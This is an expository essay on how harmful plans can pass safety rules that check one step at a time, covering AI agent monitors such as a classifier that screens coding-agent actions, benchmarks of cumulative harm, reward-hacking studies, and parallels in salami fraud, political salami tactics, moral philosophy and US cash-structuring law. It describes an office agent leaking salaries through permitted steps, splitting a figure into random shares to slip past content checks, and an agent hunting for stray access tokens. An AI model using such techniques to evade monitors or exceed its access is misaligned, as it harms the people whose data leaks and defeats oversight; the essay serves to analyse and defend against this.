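# Dangerous plans assembled from individually innocuous steps

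## How a harmful plan can pass a rule that checks each step

Many safety rules judge actions one at a time. A bank checks each deposit, a chatbot's filter checks each request, and a program checks each command from an AI agent (software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a browser or an email account). Such a rule can allow every action in a series even when the actions together produce the result it was meant to prevent. This problem is old in fraud and politics, and it now matters for AI too because agents carry out long series of actions with little supervision.

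Suppose a firm uses an office agent to help with paperwork. The agent may read the payroll file to answer employees' questions about their pay, and it may send email outside the firm because it writes to suppliers. The firm forbids it to delete records, change access rights or copy passwords, and a program checks each action against that list of forbidden actions before allowing it. The agent then reads the payroll file and emails the contents to a stranger. The program allows both steps because neither is on the list, and the stranger receives every salary in the firm.

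Each of the agent's two actions is a *step*, meaning a single action, request or transaction that a rule can allow or block. A *plan* is a set of steps that someone chooses because together they bring about a result. The firm's list consists of *category-level rules*, which forbid kinds of action, such as copying passwords, without naming any particular plan. The program applies the list as a *single-step rule* because it decides on each step without regard to earlier ones. Under a *cumulative rule*, the decision on a step depends on earlier steps or on their total effect. For example, a cumulative rule could forbid outside email once the agent has opened the payroll file. That rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also have blocked the harmless note to a supplier that the agent had to write an hour later.

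An *innocuous step* here is one that falls outside every forbidden category when judged alone. Both steps met this definition, but an innocuous step can still have bad effects. The email did all the damage, yet it counted as innocuous because the firm's list had no category for it.

The email contained the salaries, so checking that step alone may be enough to catch the leak, depending on what the checking program receives. If it receives the full message and can detect pay data, a rule against sending pay data outside the firm will catch the leak. If it receives only the tool's name and the address, or if the message is a summary that could have come from anywhere, it also needs a record of what the agent read earlier. The same email can therefore be innocuous under one firm's rules and forbidden under another's.

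The example follows a pattern that *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) expresses as a formula. An agent takes actions a₁ to a_T. For every t, safe(a_t | context_t) is true, meaning that each action is safe given its immediate context, but the whole sequence violates a safety property. The paper opens with an accidental case, in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team, and the agent emails the raw customer records along with the summary. Nobody chose these steps in order to leak data, so they are not a plan. But a rule that checks one step at a time treats accidents and plans alike, and an opponent can take the same steps deliberately.

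### Why guards write rules by category

The people who guard a system cannot forbid every harmful plan directly, because an inventive opponent will use plans they have not thought of. They hope instead to list the kinds of action that any such plan would need, so that they can forbid those without having to guess the rest. For example, an intruder will probably want somebody's credentials and a way to get data out, whatever he is after.

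Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, guards its programming agent Claude Code in this way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second language model, the classifier, that compares proposed actions with more than twenty default block rules before the actions run. The rules, none of which describes a plan, fall into four groups: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Many actions, including file reads and edits inside the project folder, never reach the classifier because Anthropic judged that they have little potential for harm. Such checks are in wide use, since auto mode is the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

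Auto mode is only partly a single-step rule, because its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far, though not the contents of the files the agent has read. It could therefore connect an outgoing email with the agent's earlier access to the payroll. One of the block rules forbids sending internal data outside, and applying that rule requires some idea of where the data came from. Categories that name an effect ("leaking") often implicitly require a checker to consider earlier steps, unlike categories that name an act ("deleting a file").

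### The argument

The reasoning behind the worry fits in four lines.

1. Guards can list kinds of harmful action, but they cannot list in advance the harmful plans that an inventive opponent might make.
2. They apply the list to one step at a time.
3. Some harmful plans consist only of steps that fall outside every listed kind.
4. Therefore the rule passes some harmful plans.

The conclusion follows from lines 2 and 3 alone. Line 1 explains why the guards cannot repair the rule by adding the missing plan to it. After a leak, the firm can add "payroll file, then outside email" to its list. But the agent can also put the figures into a shared folder that a contractor can open, and the firm learns of that route the same way, by suffering a leak.

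Line 2 is a claim about practice that is true of some systems but not others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), written after the company had paused internal access to a long-running model, says that many safety controls for AI assistants are built around individual actions, and warns that steps which each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work. The argument as stated does not apply to systems whose guards do this.

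The argument depends mostly on line 3. It requires only that such plans exist, so one example proves it for the office agent. But it does not hold for every list of forbidden steps. A firm that forbids all outside email has blocked the plan in this example, and an agent that can read files but cannot write or send anything can carry out hardly any such plans. Some harms may also need at least one step that any sensible list would forbid. Guards can always make line 3 false by forbidding enough steps, but they are reluctant to do so because they bought the agent to write to suppliers.

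### Disguised steps and gradual build-ups

Two other failures look much like this one and need different cures.

A disguised harmful request contains a forbidden step that the checker fails to recognise, such as a destructive command hidden inside an ordinary-looking script. The remedy is to examine the step more closely. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the program, and if the agent strings several commands together, the classifier treats the whole string as one action. Closer examination doesn't help with the payroll file when the list has no category for either step. A rough test for distinguishing the two cases is to judge each step by itself, with its full contents visible. The plan relied on disguise if any step then matches a forbidden category; otherwise,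 the harm lies in the combination.

*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screens, applies a test of this sort to its own tasks. The user's request is harmless in intent, and each page the agent reads is harmless alone. A careful reader would see the harm only by putting the request and the pages together. Each task places a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between the two on different pages, and no text points out the conflict. For example, one page might list a guest's allergy, another a dish's ingredients, and a third an order of that dish for that guest. Every task also has a safe twin in which one fact about the object differs, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything. *SEAM* differs from the payroll example because it scatters information, while the harmful act is a single confirmation at the end. But it does separate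 combined harm from harmful intent and from pages that are harmful on their own, the two sources of harm that earlier benchmarks had relied on.

Checkers also make mistakes about single steps. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. This error rate is high, but because the errors concern single steps, it is not evidence for line 3.

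In a gradual build-up, steps that each look harmless lead to one that is openly forbidden. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began to search configuration files for other access tokens it might use. Looking for stray credentials is on the list of forbidden kinds of step, so a single-step rule does stop the agent, but late. Whether the delay matters depends on how much harm the earlier steps have already done.

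Dhodapkar and Pishori measured how well and how early step-by-step checks catch violations. They ran Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, through 40 simulated office and programming tasks and held back 72 of the 357 recorded runs for testing. Of those 72 runs, 38 ended in a violation. A simple filter flagged any use of a network tool and any code execution involving sensitive data. It caught 44.7% of the violations, often too late to help, and wrongly flagged 55.9% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step with no memory of the others caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

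These figures slightly overstate the case against single-step rules. Dhodapkar and Pishori counted a run as a violation when the agent had touched sensitive data and then used the network in a way it could not undo, so they defined the harm as a combination from the start. They also could not check the contents of emails when labelling runs, and some of the "leaks" may have been properly cleaned summaries. Their data still helps distinguish a gradual build-up from a sudden combination, because they graded each moment of a run on five levels of risk. From "mild", the second-lowest level, agents went straight to a violation on 13% of their next steps, compared with 7% from each of the two levels above it. This is partly because the mild level was most common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Even so, a monitor that waited for an agent to become visibly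 dangerous would have missed many of these cases.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The four-line argument shows only that a given single-step rule passes at least one harmful plan. Writers on AI safety often have in mind the much stronger claim that whatever list the guards write, a capable enough planner can always find a harmful plan that passes it. The argument doesn't establish this, because a harmful plan that passes one list is little evidence that another will pass the next, and such a plan may exist without anyone ever finding it.

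*Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI that maximises a numerical score for outcomes will treat any rule that lowers its score as an obstacle, and that a sufficiently smart one will get round it. Another LessWrong post, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, makes the more cautious claim that an AI under a new restriction will "often" be motivated to choose a strategy as close as possible to the banned one.

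Let U(π) be how well a plan π serves the planner's goal, and let S be the set of plans that the rules exclude. The planner picks the plan with the highest U outside S. If the best plan overall is in S, and it scored well for reasons that similar plans share, the planner will tend to pick a similar plan just outside S. This happens only when the planner chooses plans by their results and the setting allows too many similar plans for the rule-writers to describe them all. They could go through every square in noughts and crosses, but they couldn't list every way a plan might use an office's shared folders, calendars, printers and contractors.

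Companies already behave somewhat like this under the law. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI that exploits gaps in its instructions with a corporation whose lawyers find legal ways to avoid tax, and observes that laws and constitutions are not precise enough to rule out conduct that is immoral but legal. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever raises a score, to train language models in 72 simulated settings governed by social rules. The models learned strategies that technically complied with the rules but defeated their purpose, and existing safeguards did little to prevent this. In a setting about social-media engagement, the trained model outperformed a baseline method that involved no training by a factor of 25. This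 supports the idea that better search finds more loopholes, but does not show that it always will. The results also covered loopholes of any kind, not only those in which harmless steps add up to harm.

Planners have limits, which weakens the strong claim that some harmful plan will always pass the rules. Each new rule removes some of the easier harmful plans, so the easiest one left is harder than before. Rules can be enough without making harm impossible, provided the remaining plans are beyond the planner's ability or more trouble than doing the job honestly. The usual reply is that rules written by the same people share the same blind spots, so a trick that defeats one may defeat the next ten. Both points seem right, and which matters more will depend on the planner and the setting. An unqualified "always" is too strong in any case, as the agent that can only read files shows. The claim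 is worth debating for rules loose enough to leave the agent useful.

Formal results do not settle the matter. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, every agent eventually commits a violation with probability 1, because they built the model so that the recorded exposure to sensitive data never goes down and every level of risk leaves some chance of moving up. But real agents finish the job and stop, as they point out.

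In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program may run, and must base every approval on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper proves that no such gatekeeper can certify every safe program. A program might work on a puzzle and perform a forbidden operation only if it finds a solution, which makes it safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that could certify every safe program of this form would also reveal, for every computation, whether it runs forever, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not settled.

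The theorem is about the difficulty of approving a program before it runs, so it does not prove the strong claim. The forbidden operation in these programs is a single, recognisable step, and a guard who watches the program run will catch it. The theorem also allows for a rulebook that admits no harmful programs, though such a rulebook must reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows that a sound rulebook of n bits always omits a compliant program of about n bits. His simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the trouble comes from programs designed to cause it and seldom from typical ones. Instead of a perfect rulebook, he offers a checkable list that contains every program that must be admitted and none that must be refused, with no guarantee about the programs in between.

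## When harmless steps add up to a harmful whole

According to line 3 of the argument, some harmful plans consist only of steps that fall outside every forbidden category. How often that happens depends on how the steps combine. Small amounts can add up to a large one. Pieces that are useless on their own can be dangerous together, like the payroll file and the outside email. A step can also change what people consider normal, so they judge the next one more leniently than they would have at the start.

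### Small amounts that add up

In salami fraud, a thief takes a tiny amount from each of many accounts. In the classic case, a bank programmer collects fractions of a cent. The article *Salami Fraud* explains that a bank's computer calculates interest to several decimal places and then rounds to the nearest cent, up about half the time and down the rest. A programmer can make it always round down and put the leftover fractions into his own account. If he takes 0.4 cents a month from each of 10 million accounts, he gets $40,000 a month, while each customer loses less than five cents a year.

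The famous stories of this kind are mostly hearsay. In *Computer programmer steals insignificant interest on savings?*, a post to an internet discussion group, Churchill (1993) repeats a story he had heard about a programmer at the Bank of Hawaii who made about $40,000 a month this way. He began to wonder whether it was a legend after an instructor told him much the same story with different details. The sum is also doubtful, because at 0.4 cents per account each month the thief would have needed 10 million accounts, in a state with little more than a million people. But about 270,000 accounts would have been enough if the bank rounded interest every day and the thief gained half a cent per account each time.

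In *The first salami attack?* (2007), a security blogger asked readers for the first documented salami theft. The only citation he added afterwards was Thomas Whiteside's 1978 book *Computer Capers*. Snopes' fact-checking article *The Salami Technique* quotes several cases from that book. In one, which Snopes describes as "supposedly real", an embezzler took 20 or 30 cents at a time from 300 checking accounts and never touched any account more than three times a year. He would have taken at most $270 a year. In another, two programmers at a New York garment firm raised each colleague's weekly tax deduction by two cents, credited the money to their own tax accounts, and received it as tax refunds. They gained about a dollar a year per colleague.

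The reported thefts are small, and the large ones are known only from stories, but taking a little from many people can still be profitable. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission obtained a court order against an international scheme that it held responsible for more than $10 million in unauthorised charges, many of them small, to consumers' credit and debit cards.

Salami fraud is also a poor example for line 3. Moving a customer's money into an employee's account is theft whatever the amount, and any sensible list forbids it. The programmer succeeds because nobody examines fractions of a cent, so by the test in the previous section he relies on disguise. A better example is structuring, in which someone splits cash transactions so that each stays below the reporting threshold. A clerk who carefully examines a single deposit still finds nothing that requires a report.

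### Pieces that are useless apart

Half of a salami fraud does half of the harm. With other plans, half of the steps do no harm at all.

Suppose the office agent is trying to leak a salary of 41,000, and the firm now searches every outgoing email for pay data. The agent picks a random number between 0 and 99,999, say 73,512, and emails it to one address. It then emails 67,488 to another. The two numbers add up to 141,000, and a recipient who has both drops the leading 1 to get the salary. Because the agent was equally likely to pick any first number, each number alone is compatible with every salary below 100,000, so inspecting only one of the emails cannot reveal the salary. Cryptographers call this technique *secret sharing* and use it for honest purposes such as protecting keys.

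Plans of this kind are also fragile, because guards can stop the whole plan by blocking one piece that the planner cannot replace. A firm that stops either of the two emails prevents the whole leak, whereas a bank that stops half of the slices in a salami fraud prevents only half of the loss. But the pieces are hard for guards to spot because each one looks like ordinary work.

### Steps that become the new normal

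In politics, *salami tactics* means taking in small steps what an opponent would have defended against a single large attempt. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand their territory, traces the term at least to the late 1940s. Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader at the time, claimed that he had defeated his rivals by inciting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". His main target was the centre-right Smallholders' Party. Once such a party has expelled its right wing, its former moderates become its new right wing, and its enemies can demand that they be expelled too.

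In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American strategist Thomas Schelling explained that the method works because each step differs too little from the one before to be worth a quarrel. His example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which is not quite going in. When nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he starts to wade, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

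Schelling traced this weakness to the commitment. A country may promise to defend a border, but it will not start a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across. The promise does not apply below some level of trespass, and usually nobody knows exactly what that level is. An intruder can test it with a small move that he can disown as an accident if he meets resistance. If he meets none, he has a precedent and can go further. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* apply this to West Berlin during the Cold War. In their scenario, the Soviet Union sends a division to calm a border clash, closes the road to the city in the name of sovereignty, and lets the East Germans offer supplies to the people it has cut off. The West has to decide at each move whether this is an invasion, and it loses the city before it can decide.

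Comparing each step only with the last one is an error because small advances can add up without limit. Suppose xₜ is how far the intruder has got after step t, and the defender tolerates a step if xₜ − xₜ₋₁ is at most some small distance d. After n steps the intruder can be n × d from where he began, and nothing limits n. If the defender instead compares each position with the starting point, and tolerates it only if xₜ − x₀ is at most D, he stops the intruder at D however small the steps are.

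This failure occurs only if the judge's standard shifts. If the parents' rule had been "no deeper than your ankles", they could have applied it to each step without remembering the others. A program with a fixed list of forbidden actions is therefore safe from salami tactics in a way that a person is not, provided the list describes the position the agent has reached as well as the change it is making. A person or language model that treats earlier approvals as precedents may keep approving steps until the agent has reached the harmful outcome. Schelling advised a country that cannot draw its line exactly to acquire a reputation for occasionally reacting when it need not. That would unsettle an intruder, but it would suit an office poorly, because most of the people near the line there are employees doing their jobs.

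### Whether the single steps do any harm

People who defend a small contribution to a large harm often argue that it made no difference. In *Thought experiment 11*, Edmonds describes someone who crosses a fine lawn at night despite a "keep off" sign. He leaves no perceptible mark, but the garden would be ruined if everyone did the same.

The philosopher Derek Parfit sharpened this puzzle in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit called these men the Harmless Torturers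 and held that they act just as wrongly as before.

He gave two possible explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Pain may get worse by amounts too small to notice, so that each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms that add up to a great harm. Or, if such increases are not harms, each torturer's act is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause great suffering. The second explanation judges an act by the total it contributes to, as a cumulative rule does.

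Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that harmless torturers are possible. He imagines a victim attached to a machine with a thousand switches. The victim says he is not in pain when every switch is off, and says he is in pain when they are all on. If every state felt exactly like the one before it, he would have to give the same answer throughout, so at least one switch must change how he feels. The change may be very slight. He might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He might also miss the difference when he compares the two states directly, and notice only that one feels like no current and the other doesn't.

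Kagan concludes that all such cases contain triggers, steps at which the harm jumps. His main example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group of buyers whose size triggers an extra order, and if he does, 25 more chickens suffer because of his purchase. In expectation he is responsible for one chicken's suffering, just as if the butcher had ordered one for him. His place in the queue does not matter. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered the same 50 chickens for 66.

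Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that there may be no sharp trigger. When a village overfishes its lake, there may be no exact number at which the stock stops being able to recover. The ancient puzzle of the heap raises the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it seems that no single grain of wheat can turn a non-heap into a heap, yet heaps exist. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes Nefsky's objection and disputes it.

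Nefsky also describes someone raising a voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, with a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. When the voltage is close to one kilovolt, a small disturbance in the machine can change the reading at any moment. The reading may therefore change just after an increase without that increase having made the difference.

The blogger replies that only the word "healthy" is vague in the fishing case. Each fish taken leaves the stock slightly worse off, so the harm comes in degrees. In the meter case, the blogger argues that some minimum voltage was enough to tip the meter given the disturbance that actually occurred, so some increase was necessary, though perhaps an earlier one. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) concludes that Nefsky exposed serious flaws in Kagan's argument without refuting its conclusion, and that the best theories of vagueness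 do imply a threshold in every case. But the threshold need not be perceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumes for pain, a step can cross the threshold without doing any morally relevant harm.

Kagan seems to me right that the harm has to enter somewhere, and Gunnemyr right that nobody may be able to notice where.

Even when a trigger exists, it is little help to a guard, because the 25th purchase looks exactly like the 24th to anyone who hasn't kept count.

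A single planner is also in a different moral position from the torturers and the shoppers. Their cases are puzzling because each of them takes one step and can point to what all the others did. Someone who turns all thousand switches himself has plainly caused the pain. He may also know which steps will trigger harm. Kagan admits that his argument about expected harm fails for a customer who knows from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day.

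In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) uses an example from Parfit in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel. She argues that a pint can still help to relieve the thirst without being what makes the difference. She also uses Kagan's distinction between the outcome that matters, here the men's suffering, and the underlying quantity that each act changes, here the water in the cart. The distinction is useful to people who write rules because a guard can measure the underlying quantity. He can limit the total current through the torture machine without deciding whether any one switch hurts. This works for harms that accumulate, but he has nothing similar to measure in the case of the two random numbers, since the first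 one brings its recipient no closer to the salary.

### Three meanings of "innocuous"

Someone who calls a step innocuous may mean that it has no bad effect, that it breaks no rule, or that it shows no sign of a harmful purpose. A step is often innocuous in one of these senses but not in another. The payroll email had a very bad effect without breaking any rule. Stealing 0.4 cents breaks an important rule, though it has almost no effect. An employee who asks which security cameras are out of order has broken no rule and harmed nobody, but his employer has a reason to wonder why he wants to know. The first of the two random numbers is innocuous in all three senses.

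Line 3 requires only steps that break no rule. Such steps can still do damage or arouse suspicion, and overlooking either possibility makes the guards' position look worse than it is. If one step does the damage, the guards may be able to add a category for it. If a step reveals its purpose, a more attentive checker may catch it, but will also wrongly block some honest employees, since they ask about cameras too. The guards have to look at other steps only when a step breaks no rule, does no damage by itself and gives no reason for suspicion.

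### How finely a harm can be cut

Some harmful acts still contain a harmful step however finely a planner divides them. If a thief moves $40,000 of other people's money in ten million transfers, every transfer still takes money without its owner's consent. A category survives splitting if, however someone divides an act in that category, at least one of the parts is in it too. "Taking money without consent" survives splitting, but "depositing more than a set amount" does not, because the parts can all be smaller than that amount. "Sending a message that contains pay data" doesn't survive either, as the example of the two random numbers shows.

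Some kinds of step remain harmful however finely a plan is split, but a checker can stop them only if it can recognise them. For example, a thief who has stolen a customer's password can order a payment that looks like any other. The transfer is harmful whatever its size because the customer has not consented to it, and the bank cannot see this in the payment order. The bank cannot forbid all payments, but it can ask the customer to confirm this one.

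Where the pieces come together also matters. Stolen bank money has to move through the bank's own records, so the bank has a chance to stop the harmful step. But information can be combined elsewhere. The recipient of the two numbers can add them up at home, where the firm has no checker, and someone who splits a harmful task among requests to an AI model can likewise put the answers together himself.

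Line 3 is therefore false when a plan requires a step that is harmful at any size, that the checker can recognise, and that the guards have listed. The guards will be willing to list a step that honest work seldom needs. For instance, an office agent seldom needs to pay the firm's money into a new account, so the firm can require a manager's approval each time. Line 3 is true when every step the plan needs also occurs in honest work and looks the same there, or when the steps are combined beyond the guards' reach. The leaked salaries are an example as long as the agent has to both read the payroll file and write to suppliers.

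Splitting also has practical drawbacks. Suppose a thief takes A in n equal slices, and a slice of size s has a probability p(s) of drawing a complaint. He can expect n × p(A/n) complaints. If halving each slice only halves the chance that its owner complains, he gains nothing, because he must take from twice as many people. Smaller slices help him only where p falls faster than the size of the slice. That may happen below one cent, since bank statements do not show fractions of a cent. But if even one customer in a million complained, ten million slices would produce about ten complaints, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000 if customers act independently.

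The slices also have to collect somewhere. Snopes recounts a legend in which a programmer at a mail-order company diverted rounded-off cents from sales commissions into an account under the invented name Zwana. He chose the name because the computer processed accounts in alphabetical order and he wanted the last one. Nobody noticed for three years, until the company decided to honour the holders of the first and last accounts on its list as a publicity exercise and found that Zwana did not exist.

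## How the law treats acts split to stay within the rules

Legislators dealt with split acts long before AI agents existed. The most familiar case is structuring, which means splitting up cash deposits to avoid a bank's report. Legislators and courts have four ways to counter this and similar tricks. They can add up the steps a person takes in a set period, punish the purpose behind the split, judge a whole pattern of conduct, or treat separate pieces of work as one project. All four require information that isn't needed for a rule that applies to each step alone.

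### Adding up over a period

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and other crimes. Under the federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. It must include transactions at all its US branches and total cash paid in separately from cash taken out.

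Suppose a customer splits $28,500 into three deposits of $9,500, and the bank knows that all three are his. Whether anyone reports him depends on where and when he makes the deposits.

| How the customer makes the three deposits | Highest total at one bank in one business day | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| All on Tuesday, at three branches of one bank | $28,500 | Yes |
| On Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, at one bank | $9,500 | No |
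| On Friday, Saturday and Monday, at one bank | $19,000 | Yes, because Saturday's deposit counts as Monday's |
| All on Tuesday, at three different banks | $9,500 | No |

The rule limits how much a customer can deposit each day without a report, but not the total over time, because the bank starts a new count every business day. A customer who spreads out his deposits can pay in $10,000 every business day without a report, which comes to about $2.5 million in a year of 250 business days.

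A longer period would close this gap, and the law sets one for some payments. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires businesses such as car dealers to add up the cash they receive over 12 months for one sale, or for related sales, and to report it within 15 days once the total passes $10,000. If a buyer pays $9,500 towards a car in January and another $9,500 in February, the dealer must file a report after the second payment. The dealer can add these up because both payments are for the same car. Bank deposits have no such link, and a 12-month total would include many people who live on cash. A waiter who deposits $200 of tips a week would pass $10,000 before the end of the year.

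To count a person's deposits together, a bank needs only a running total, a clock and a way to tell which deposits are that person's. Identifying the person is the weak point, because a bank has no duty to combine two depositors' money if it does not know they are acting for the same person. Most of those wrongly caught by the count are shops and restaurants that have had a good day's trade. The rule can be wrong often and do little harm, because the bank still accepts their money and just fills in a form.

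### Punishing the purpose

In 1986 Congress made it an offence to split cash transactions "for the purpose of evading" a bank's report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets no time limit within which the deposits must fall, so it covers the customer who waits overnight. It also covers deposits at several banks. All four customers in the table could therefore be guilty. Making more, smaller deposits would not help them, because their purpose would be the same.

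A deposit record does not show why the deposit was made. Two shopkeepers might each deposit $9,500 in cash twice a week, one because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the way to the bank, and the other to avoid being reported to the Treasury. Only the second has committed an offence, but their bank statements look the same.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned how much a person has to know to be guilty. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees, without filing a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques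 for less than $10,000 each.

The daily count worked on at least some of these visits. According to the dissenting opinion, Ratzlaf and his wife each tried to buy a cheque at some banks, but cancelled when they heard that the bank would have to file a report. They then used other banks, and he paid off $76,000 of the debt in cheques of $9,500.

The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Ratzlaf if he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to evade it, and they convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. It held that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, because the penalty applied to people "willfully violating" the law, and the word "willfully" would add nothing if intending to avoid the report were enough.

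Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote for the majority, also said that splitting cash is not always sinister. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to lower her chance of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that news of a large deposit would attract burglars. Ginsburg noted that people openly split other things too, and cited an 1873 case in which the Court found nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent tax on cheques of $20 or more. Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the dissenters that breaking up tens of thousands of dollars to get round a bank's reporting duty is hardly innocuous. He argued that anyone who does it already knows the government takes an interest in large cash payments.

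Congress overrode the decision later in 1994 by removing the word "willfully" from the penalty for structuring. Prosecutors now have to prove that a person split the transactions, knew of the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it, but not that the person knew splitting them was a crime. Ginsburg's business owner is a criminal even if she owes no tax and has never heard of the offence. She may well not have, because in 1988 the Treasury considered making banks tell their customers about it and then dropped the idea.

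### Reading a purpose from the deposits

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined what happened when investigators had to infer this purpose. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, was using the offence to take money through civil forfeiture, which lets the government keep property connected with an offence without convicting its owner. Its agents needed only probable cause to seize an account, and they mostly relied on the pattern of transactions to establish it. They generally interviewed the owner later the same day, before he knew his money was gone, and used his answers as evidence that he had known the rule and meant to evade it.

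TIGTA drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. It dropped five that did not fit and could not classify another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases (91%), it found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or had been used for any other illegal activity. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

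Most of the people affected ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. In 54 investigations the owners offered a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners whose money was legal took her case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

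The audit's 91% figure covers only cases that investigators chose to pursue, so it does not show that 91% of people who structure cash are honest. TIGTA suspected that some prosecutors' preference for quick seizures and negotiated settlements had influenced that choice. It also thought that the deposits in many of these cases might indicate tax avoidance that the agents never established.

Whether the 252 cases count as mistakes depends on what one thinks the rule is for. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes Richard Weber, then head of criminal investigation at the IRS, who replied that the structuring law makes no distinction between legal and illegal money. He was right about the wording, but Congress had required the reports to help investigators find criminals, and agents were now enforcing the law mostly against people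 they had not connected with any other crime. A string of $9,500 deposits is a good reason for a bank to alert the authorities, but a poor reason for agents to seize the money in a shop's account before questioning the owner.

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally obtained money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. Because the IRS could reverse this policy, some members of Congress wanted a statute. Money Laundering Watch (2017), a legal blog, reported that they had reintroduced the RESPECT Act, and in 2019 Congress enacted similar limits in the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another offence. The act also gave owners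 the right to a prompt court hearing.

Splitting up legally earned cash to avoid a report is still a crime. The reform changed only when IRS agents can seize the money. They now need some evidence of the kind of crime the reports are meant to uncover. This requirement protects honest shopkeepers, but it also helps criminals who have hidden the source of their cash well.

### Judging a pattern

Harassment cannot be measured against a threshold the way cash can. A phone call, a bunch of flowers or a car parked across the street may be harmless alone but frightening when repeated. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 therefore forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment. If there is one victim, the conduct must have occurred on at least two occasions. The harasser need not have intended harm, provided he knew or ought to have known that his behaviour amounted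 to harassment, so courts can avoid most of the inquiry into purpose that complicated structuring cases.

US employment law takes a similar view of hostile workplaces. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the Supreme Court had to decide how old the incidents in a pattern could be. Abner Morgan, a black employee of the railway company Amtrak, complained of racial discrimination over several years. He had to file his complaint within 300 days of the unlawful practice, but some of the incidents were older than that.

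The Court distinguished single decisions from a hostile workplace. A dismissal or a refused promotion is complete on the day it happens, and the employee has 300 days from then to complain about it. A hostile workplace builds up from many acts, some of them too slight to sue over alone. If at least one of these acts happened in the 300 days before the complaint, a court may consider the whole series.

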